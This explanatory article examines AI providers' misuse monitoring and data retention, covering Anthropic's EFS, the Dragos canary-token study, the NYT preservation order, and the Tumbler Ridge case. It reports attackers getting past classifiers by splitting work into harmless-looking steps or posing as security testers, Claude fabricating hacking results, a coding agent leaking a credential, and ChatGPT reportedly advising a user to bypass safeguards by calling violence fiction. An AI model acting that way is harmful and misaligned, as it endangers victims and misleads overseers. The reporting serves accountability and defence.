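The technical details of OpenAI's system were not public when the company previewed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, gives an idea of what they might be. It discusses confidential computing, in which a processor shields a program's data from the people who run the machine, and remote attestation, in which the hardware proves which program it is running. A customer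 could then release its key only to a program it had approved.

Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. A safety team needs to change its classifiers quickly when attackers change their methods, but each update produces a new program for customers to approve. If customers approve every update without reviewing it, the proof is worth much less.

### When the customer is the attacker, or does nothing

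Both systems work best when the customer is a victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does, and it knows more about who should be using the key. Its staff can also recognise an authorised security test that an outsider might mistake for an attack. This is useful when attackers are rare, because most alerts may then be false.

If alerts go only to the customer, a customer that is itself the attacker could use them to learn which requests were flagged and adjust the next ones. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who gets EFS, and the banks and large companies that helped design it are unlikely to be fronts for criminals. But the risk grows if Anthropic extends EFS to smaller customers, or to products whose users Anthropic has never checked.

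Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR exception, and probably will under EFS. They could catch a company that openly asks for help with a weapon, but they are less likely to catch one that breaks the work into harmless-looking steps, which is the problem EFS is meant to solve.

OpenAI is better placed here because it learns that an alert exists. If several severe alerts about hacking come from one account, it can suspend the account without the customer's agreement, but it would have to decide without reading the evidence. A customer that appeals chooses what to show, so a dishonest one could hand over only the innocent part of a conversation. An honest law firm might be unable to share the requests that would clear it, because they could be privileged.

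An honest customer may also fail to act on an alert. Help Net Security observes that under EFS the customer becomes responsible for staffing the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty at night for this, but a smaller firm may have one overworked administrator who doesn't open the alert until Monday. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for a response and does not describe what happens when a customer ignores an alert.

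Neither company explains what happens if the customer deletes or edits the stored text. The customer controls a copy kept in its own account, which is the main attraction for a bank. But unless something prevents tampering, a dishonest employee with the right permissions could remove the requests that show a pattern before the monitor compares them.

Attacks that involve several customers are even harder to detect. If the thief has keys from five companies and uses each for a fifth of the work, the evidence is split among five separate stores. OpenAI could notice five alerts of the same category at about the same time, but only if each fifth of the work was suspicious enough to trigger one. Anthropic argues that detection has to work across accounts, but it has not said whether EFS can compare traffic from different customers.

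Some of the missing details would determine how well the systems work: the length of the monitoring window, how often alerts are wrong, how severe a pattern must be to trigger an alert, and whether anyone outside the companies will test the answers. A company has good reason to keep the window's length secret, since attackers could use it to space out their requests. It could still let an independent tester measure how many staged attacks the system catches and publish only the result.

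### Two million planted secrets

Customers cannot normally check whether a company keeps its promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that in 2026 the security company Dragos put traceable secrets, known as canary tokens, into two million prompts. It found three breached providers, stolen prompts and some companies that ignored ZDR settings.

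*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers sent prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys, including keys to empty AWS accounts. Because every secret appeared in only one request, if somebody later tried a key, the researchers knew which request it came from and which companies had handled that request.

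Many of the requests passed through companies that customers rarely think about. OpenRouter, for example, offers hundreds of models through one API and forwards each request to a provider that runs the model. That provider may forward it to another company, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt and answer. Dragos traced about 2,000 such routes (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). One router was sending traffic to an undisclosed marketplace. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens, the word fragments that models read, to every prompt. Several hundred routes ran through a system that nobody could identify.

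Attackers had breached at least three providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly took those too.

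In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had been marked for ZDR, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. The providers may not have stored these requests, because an intruder inside a provider's systems can copy a prompt while the model is answering it. Constantin quotes Moore's remark that a privacy setting is no help once the attacker "is already inside". ZDR still limits the damage if a provider honours it, because the intruder cannot take prompts from before the break-in, whereas a 30-day log could expose a month of them at once.

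Some data leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sent each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who turned on logging could keep everything. The resellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. They tried the planted passwords on the researchers' test servers.

Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data collection. On 24 November MiniMax, a Chinese developer, published a notice about similar behaviour in its own systems, saying that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has identified and deleted the links, and it reports no sign that prompts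 or answers reached anyone else. If that account is right, a tool meant to protect the service broke the promise not to keep data. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to avoid the same mistake in monitoring systems that process far more than links.

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model. Dragos had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and began adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

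OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. They may not be the same three that Dragos found had been breached, because OpenRouter also acted on evidence that providers were breaking their own data policies.

Dragos sells security services and so benefits from alarming results, but some of the companies involved have confirmed parts of its account. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed that an intruder had downloaded samples of customers' prompts, including five of the planted secrets. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected the samples for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the private store holding them. Customers who had studied only the company's safety logging would have missed this copy of their prompts.

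The test can show that a promise was broken, but not that one was kept. If a provider secretly stores every prompt and nobody tries the keys or opens the links, Dragos sees nothing. The three breaches are therefore a minimum. They also don't show how common breaches are, because the routes were not a random sample of the market, and a customer's prompts pass through fewer companies if the customer buys directly from a large developer than if the customer takes the cheapest offer in a marketplace. Buying directly still leaves some doubt, because the tests also recorded large American providers returning to open links. This might have been automatic security scanning, or it might have involved stored copies.

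If the insurer stored its own logs under EFS, fewer companies would hold a copy. The insurer would also be responsible for protecting about a month of prompts that would not have been stored under ZDR.

### The New York Times order

A court can also make a company keep data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models without permission, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their work. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

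On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI therefore kept these customers' data past the usual 30-day limit, including chats that users had deleted and could no longer see.

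The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI challenged the order on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge in June. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately from its ordinary systems and limited access to a small legal and security team.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved for the case and continue preserving data from accounts the news organisations had identified. In November, Wang separately ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

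The case helps explain why some businesses objected to a 30-day log even if they trusted Anthropic. The company that holds a log may have to keep it longer, or show it to the other side in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the customer. Under EFS, a court could still order the insurer to preserve or produce the logs in its own account. But the insurer would know about the order and could contest it, whereas OpenAI's users had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them.

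## Two misuse campaigns found by watching accounts

In 2026, Anthropic argued for keeping business customers' data, and one of its examples was espionage, in which each request can look harmless. It had uncovered such a campaign in 2025, when hackers used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, another kind of misuse spread over many requests.

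Anthropic's own accounts of the two cases give these dates and figures:

| | Espionage | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| First activity | No date given | No date given |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | No date given; in one company's case, while copying was still going on |
| Bans | Over the next ten days | No date given |
| Notification | Victims and authorities, as the investigation went on | Other AI companies, cloud hosts and authorities; no date given |
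| Publication | 13 November 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
| Size | About 30 targets; number of accounts not given | About 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges |

Without the dates of first activity, outsiders can't work out how long either kind of misuse went unnoticed.

### Espionage through Claude Code

The hackers built software that ran most of each attack, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A person entered a target, such as a technology company, bank, chemical manufacturer or government agency. The software then divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained,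 but doesn't say which signal revealed it.

That was too late for some victims. The hackers had already taken private data and created ways to get back in, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. Banning the hackers' Claude accounts could not undo this. Only the victims could shut the hackers out, so they needed Anthropic to tell them about the break-ins.

Anthropic could warn the victims because its record of an agent's work includes the results that software sends back to the agent. The requests would have shown whose systems the hackers were attacking and much of what they found there. A hacker who runs ordinary tools on a private computer sends no such data to the tools' makers. Claude also wrote up each stage of the work, which let the hackers resume after a break and probably helped the investigators. If the hackers had used an account with zero data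 retention, Anthropic might have had little of this to read.

But the records included Claude's mistakes. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen logins that didn't work, so an entry describing a successful break-in didn't prove that one had happened. Anthropic writes that it validated a handful of successes but doesn't explain how, and there may have been others it didn't confirm. SC Media took "a handful" to mean 10 to 17 per cent of the targets, or three to five organisations. CyberScoop wrote in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets.

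Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Those records cover everything Claude did but only the human work that passed through Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software, which people did. People also checked Claude's results at several points. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. The estimate is best read as Claude's share of the work of running the attacks, and its share of the whole operation was probably lower.

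The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a shorter post with the same title. Anthropic had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. This lowered the claimed rate by a factor of hundreds. Outsiders had no data to check either version against.

### The case for a Chinese group

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. SC Media objected that the report didn't explain how Anthropic reached this conclusion, and that no government had publicly confirmed it.

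Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were plausible ones for China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic's usage logs showed people working from nine to six, taking weekends off and apparently stopping for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had further evidence that it could not disclose.

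Only Anthropic's logs could supply the working hours, which are weak evidence of a link to China. Several other countries share China's time zone, and hackers who wanted to look Chinese could keep Chinese office hours. The overlap with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods and campaigns, lists the group as having a likely connection to China. That listing probably relies on Anthropic's report, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

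Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers chose an American model, since they have private models and Anthropic was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work and the hackers expected their disguise to work, as it did for a while. Nothing Anthropic has published rules out either explanation.

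### What defenders wanted to know

Security teams usually expect a report like this to include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that they can search for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing defences could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also complained about the missing indicators.

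Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. She wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, and how reliable Claude's work was.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. This answers part of the complaint, because those partners could protect themselves and perhaps their customers. But a company without such an agreement could not check whether the hackers had been in its network, and independent researchers still could not test the report's claims.

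Anthropic may have changed its practice since then. Maier writes in *AI in the Crosshairs* (2026) that the company's September 2026 threat report includes indicators for each case.

### 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do it with Claude, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three companies of getting around both restrictions:

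| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions to satisfy censors | Metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, computer vision and work as an agent | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
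| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure; the timing also fitted the company's public product plans |

Many of the individual requests would have looked like ordinary office work, such as asking for a careful analysis of some data. They stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. Accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a keen programmer might reach in a few months, so checking one account at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

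The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic could have found links like these from billing records and metadata, even if it had stored no prompts. But it would have needed the text, or at least some fingerprint of it, to notice the repeated prompts and work out which abilities the companies wanted.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting answers and had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it let the accounts run to watch them, couldn't close them fast enough, or found the switch in its logs afterwards. It describes its early view of MiniMax's campaign as unprecedented, so it probably found the other two campaigns at a later stage. Bans could only stop further copying,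 because the companies already had millions of answers.

Anthropic itself was the victim here, so it had no hacked organisations to warn. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud hosts and authorities. Some of these partners had seen the same people active on their own services, which helped Anthropic identify the people involved.

The companies got access partly through resellers, which open large numbers of accounts and sell the use of them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. An account in such a network may carry requests from several customers, and one customer's requests may go through hundreds of accounts. The developer sees the reseller's payment details and internet addresses rather than the customer's. DeepSeek's researchers evidently revealed something that identified them,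 but more careful customers of the same reseller could have stayed anonymous.

These networks also sent requests through cloud hosts, which may hold the only records of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 16 million exchanges include any of that traffic.

Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the same post to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. It also published none of the underlying metadata. But if it describes the accounts accurately, their match with the profiles of named employees is much better evidence than hackers' working hours. Other companies' observations also support some of its findings. Large-scale copying very probably took place. Anthropic's further claim that the companies' recent progress depends in significant part on American models is harder to support, because its logs record what the companies collected but not how much it improved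 their models.

Vicens and Baptista (2026) reported in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of further attempts that September, after the disclosure.

### OpenAI's false fronts

The espionage campaign ran largely through Claude, so Anthropic's logs covered much of it. But propaganda campaigns often use a model for only a small part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two such campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran.

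The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports were valuable to OpenAI because they described work done elsewhere. They gave information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

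The operation centred on the Social Research Center, a supposed research group in Latin America that the operators seem to have controlled through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Its local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) that these staff produced most of the centre's original content. A search of ChatGPT's records for AI-written propaganda would therefore have missed most of what the centre published. But the operators used ChatGPT for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

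OpenAI had to check the operators' reports against outside sources. In one report, the operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email in May 2026, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so press coverage of an event doesn't by itself show that they caused it.

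ChatGPT records from the Iranian operation showed people polishing long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafting pitches to editors under seven false names. OpenAI had to search the web to learn what became of the articles. It found almost 100 in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to the month of its report. The operators had connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, but Instagram's public account information placed one of the supposed journalists in Iran. OpenAI couldn't identify who ran the operation, though it looked like the work of a commercial firm.

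Records of model use can also connect material that looks unrelated from outside. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that, after an earlier case, an OpenAI investigator told reporters the company could not have connected certain tweets and web articles without seeing how their makers used AI. In August 2026, OpenAI described an investigation that began with some AI-written social media posts and led to a Russian-run website full of copied academic work.

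Neither company can follow its users to a competitor's model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. It says the espionage case probably reflects how hackers use other leading models too, but it can't confirm that from its logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI had the prompts but not the videos. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also confirmed that a group it had banned was one Anthropic had described in a threat report. Until the companies compared cases, each had seen only part of that group's activity.

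### What a count of bans leaves out

The number of accounts a company reports banning for fraud doesn't show what share of fraudulent accounts it caught, because it can't count the ones it missed. Suppose it bans 1,000 accounts in a year, all of them fraudulent. It caught 80 per cent if it missed another 250, but only 1 per cent if it missed 99,000.

A rise in bans is just as ambiguous, because it could mean more misuse, better detection, or a lower threshold that also catches more innocent people. It could also mean that one reseller has opened more accounts, since a reseller with 20,000 accounts would dominate almost any total. Banning a spy who needs only one account would barely change the total.

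Published cases are also not a random sample of the misuse that companies catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Only one, a distillation case, involved the Fable or Mythos models. Those models' safeguards may have kept misusers away, few misusers may have had access to them, or Anthropic may have missed those who did.

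The cases that companies catch probably also differ from those they miss. Anthropic noticed the hackers because their attack was sustained, and the copying because thousands of prompts were alike. A group that patiently sent a few varied requests a day would show neither pattern. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and concludes that operations that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. That may well be right, but the 30 don't include any operations that stayed hidden.

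Companies could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing independent ways of finding it. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one method finds *a* campaigns, another finds *b*, and *m* appear in both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. For example, if a company's classifiers find 60 campaigns and outside tips find 40, with 12 in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The company has found 88 different campaigns, or 44 per cent of that total.

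The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. But conspicuous campaigns are likely to be on both lists and quiet ones on neither, so the true total would probably be higher than 200. A company could also have a trusted team stage realistic campaigns without telling its investigators, then publish how many the investigators found and how long each took to find. That would measure detection only for the kinds of misuse the team thought to imitate, but it would show how long detection took, which both of Anthropic's disclosures leave out.

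## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account that was flagged but not reported

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Two of the victims were members of her family, five were pupils at the local secondary school, and one was an education assistant there. Another 27 people needed treatment for injuries.

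OpenAI had the conversations, an alert and people to read them. It had to decide alone what the conversations meant because this was a consumer account. Under some business arrangements, alerts go to the customer.

### What OpenAI knew

An automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. The reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for referring the case to the police.

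The letter doesn't describe the conversations, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the user, then 17, had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to contact the authorities. The company confirmed to the Canadian broadcaster CP24 (2026) that staff had considered it.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, as a police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and shared it with the police too. The company's system for catching banned users who return had missed her. O'Leary doesn't say when she used the second account or whether any classifier flagged it. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of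 Ottawa, writes that she used "various accounts" after the ban, while the letter mentions only one.

The ban therefore did little to keep her off ChatGPT, and it made it harder for OpenAI to monitor someone it already had reason to worry about. Unless the company could link the new account to the old one, its reviewers would have judged anything she wrote there without knowing what had been flagged in June.

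Separately, police had visited the home several times because of her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. They had also seized guns there within the previous two years and returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns were returned about a month before the shooting. If so, a referral in June could have been on file when officials considered the petition. It might have changed their decision, but the police already knew a good deal about the household, and accounts conflict on whether she used any of those guns.

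American prosecutors allege that from November 2025 she discussed her preparations on Discord, a messaging service, with a man who faces a charge of conspiracy to murder. If that is right, at least some of the planning took place months after the ban, which fits OpenAI's statement that it saw no imminent plan in June.

### Lawsuits and legislation

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, as The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported. Lawyers filed 30 more cases in September. On 21 September the province of British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province wants to recover its costs and obtain a court order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations.

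The plaintiffs make two main arguments, according to a column by the South Korean lawyer Jung Ho-sun (2026). One is that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the account. The other is that ChatGPT, especially GPT-4o, was a defective product that encouraged violent thinking when it should have discouraged it. A court could accept either argument and reject the other.

Much of the dispute is about who decided not to tell the police. The province alleges that safety staff recommended telling them and that the company's leaders, including Altman, overruled the staff. An amended complaint of 8 December alleges that the company rejected two such recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI stands by its account of the threshold and, as Jung notes, denies that particular executives took part.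 Both accounts could be partly true, since staff may have wanted to make a referral that the written rules didn't support. The plaintiffs are asking for the internal records, which should show what happened.

The dates of the conversations matter as much. In September the magazine Mother Jones published some of them, reporting that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article doesn't describe its sources. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that the December filing alleges she had played out such an attack with ChatGPT dozens of times. If the reviewers had most of this material in June 2025, they misjudged strong evidence, but if most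 of it came later, through an account that nobody had flagged, the main failure was in detection.

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that Altman apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The apology doesn't establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to do so. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) notes that the province is suing under California law and that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

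In 2025, no Canadian law required an AI company to report a user who seemed violent. Federal ministers questioned OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. The changes it promised them in O'Leary's letter are voluntary. In September, the federal government said that the published chats raised "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

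### The standard for telling the police

OpenAI told the Vancouver station 1130 NewsRadio that a referral in June 2025 required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It has since changed how it applies that test:

| Date | OpenAI's description of its standard |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reviewers "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases |
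| February 2026 | The risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user need not have discussed a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
| April 2026 | OpenAI "notifies" the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk |

The August wording comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). O'Leary wrote that under the February version, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The conversations therefore probably lacked at least one of those specifics, although reviewers found them alarming enough to ban the account.

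She also wrote that the company had revised the criteria "several months ago", so the revision came before the shooting. OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but she doesn't mention such a review in her letter. The company still had information about this account in February, because it gave some to the RCMP, and reviewing the banned accounts would have been little work compared with checking each day's new conversations.

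The word "imminent" remains after every revision. It suits emergencies, when officers have to reach somebody within hours, and privacy laws often allow disclosure without consent only in such cases. But the shooting came more than seven months after the ban. An imminence test tends to exclude people who are still months from acting, even though police, doctors or relatives have the most time to help them.

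OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI reserves this last step for a small number of cases and uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

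OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the number has risen. Bot Mutiny (2026) adds in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* that it gave no breakdown. To judge whether the referral system works, outsiders would need to know how many referrals led police to people with weapons and a plan, and how many concerned harmless users such as novelists. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could provide this information if it includes outcomes.

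Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. American law requires these reports. Software can recognise known images by comparing them with a database, whereas a reviewer reading about violence has to predict what the user will do.

### An illustration of false alarms

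Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot each week, roughly as many as use ChatGPT, and one in a million of them is dangerous, or 900 people. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90 per cent of those 900 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. All these numbers are invented except the size of the user base.

It catches 810 dangerous users and also flags about 900,000 harmless ones. Its precision is about 0.09 per cent, so roughly one flag in 1,100 points to a dangerous person. The cause is the low base rate, which is how common something is before anyone tests for it. In general,

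precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of dangerous users the classifier catches and *f* is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. Catching every dangerous user would barely help, because it would add only 90 correct flags to the 900,000 wrong ones. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in a million.

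Human review can screen out many of the harmless users who are flagged. Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each flag, and investigators then spend two hours on each case the reviewers pass on. At both stages, staff keep 80 per cent of the dangerous users who reach them and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| After | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Precision | Staff time per week |
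|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 810 | About 900,000 | 0.09% | None |
| Human review | 648 | About 9,000 | 6.7% | About 75,000 hours |
| Investigation | 518 | About 90 | 85% | About 19,000 hours |

A police force could work with a list that is right 85 per cent of the time. To produce it, the company needs about 2,100 full-time reviewers and 550 investigators, and strangers read the private conversations of 900,000 harmless people every week. The system still misses 382 of the 900 dangerous users, including 292 whom staff reviewed and dismissed. If one of those 292 carried out an attack, the case would look much like Tumbler Ridge.

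Reviewers would probably do worse than this in practice. A classifier flags harmless users when they sound dangerous, so reviewers will often misjudge them too. Fiction makes this harder. People often use chatbots to write stories, so companies can't treat every violent story as a threat. If ChatGPT did advise the shooter to call her scenarios fictional, companies also can't assume that every story is harmless.

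The example produces about 600 referrals a week, while OpenAI makes about 15. Neither OpenAI's referral count nor a count of bans can show whether dangerous users are rarer than one in a million or OpenAI misses most of them.

### Users in crisis

Some kinds of risk are much more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

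If the 0.15 per cent figure is right, suicidal planning occurs at 1,500 times the rate that the illustration assumes for danger to others. With unchanged error rates, about 57 per cent of the imaginary classifier's flags would then be correct, instead of 0.09 per cent.

But false alarms can affect the estimates too. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs that count, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how much real traffic matched them. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. It acknowledged in a footnote that detecting a useful share of rare cases means tolerating some false positives, but it didn't publish the error rates or say whether it had corrected for them.

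The correction could be large. Suppose only 0.06 per cent of users were actually planning suicide. A classifier that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 0.15 per cent of all users, the same as OpenAI's estimate. A classifier that missed many cases would push the estimate down. The figures are good evidence that very many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT, but they don't reliably show whether the number is half a million or two million a week.

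OpenAI's 2026 figures measure how ChatGPT responds, not how many people are in trouble. The company now gives the model short safety summaries of relevant context from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others and 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as a risk across several conversations.

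### Whether to call the police

The best-known legal duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. The Supreme Court of California held in 1976 that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The argument for extending this duty to OpenAI is that the company looked for danger, found enough to ban the user, and had information that nobody else could act on. By keeping quiet, it left the people at risk with no chance to protect themselves.

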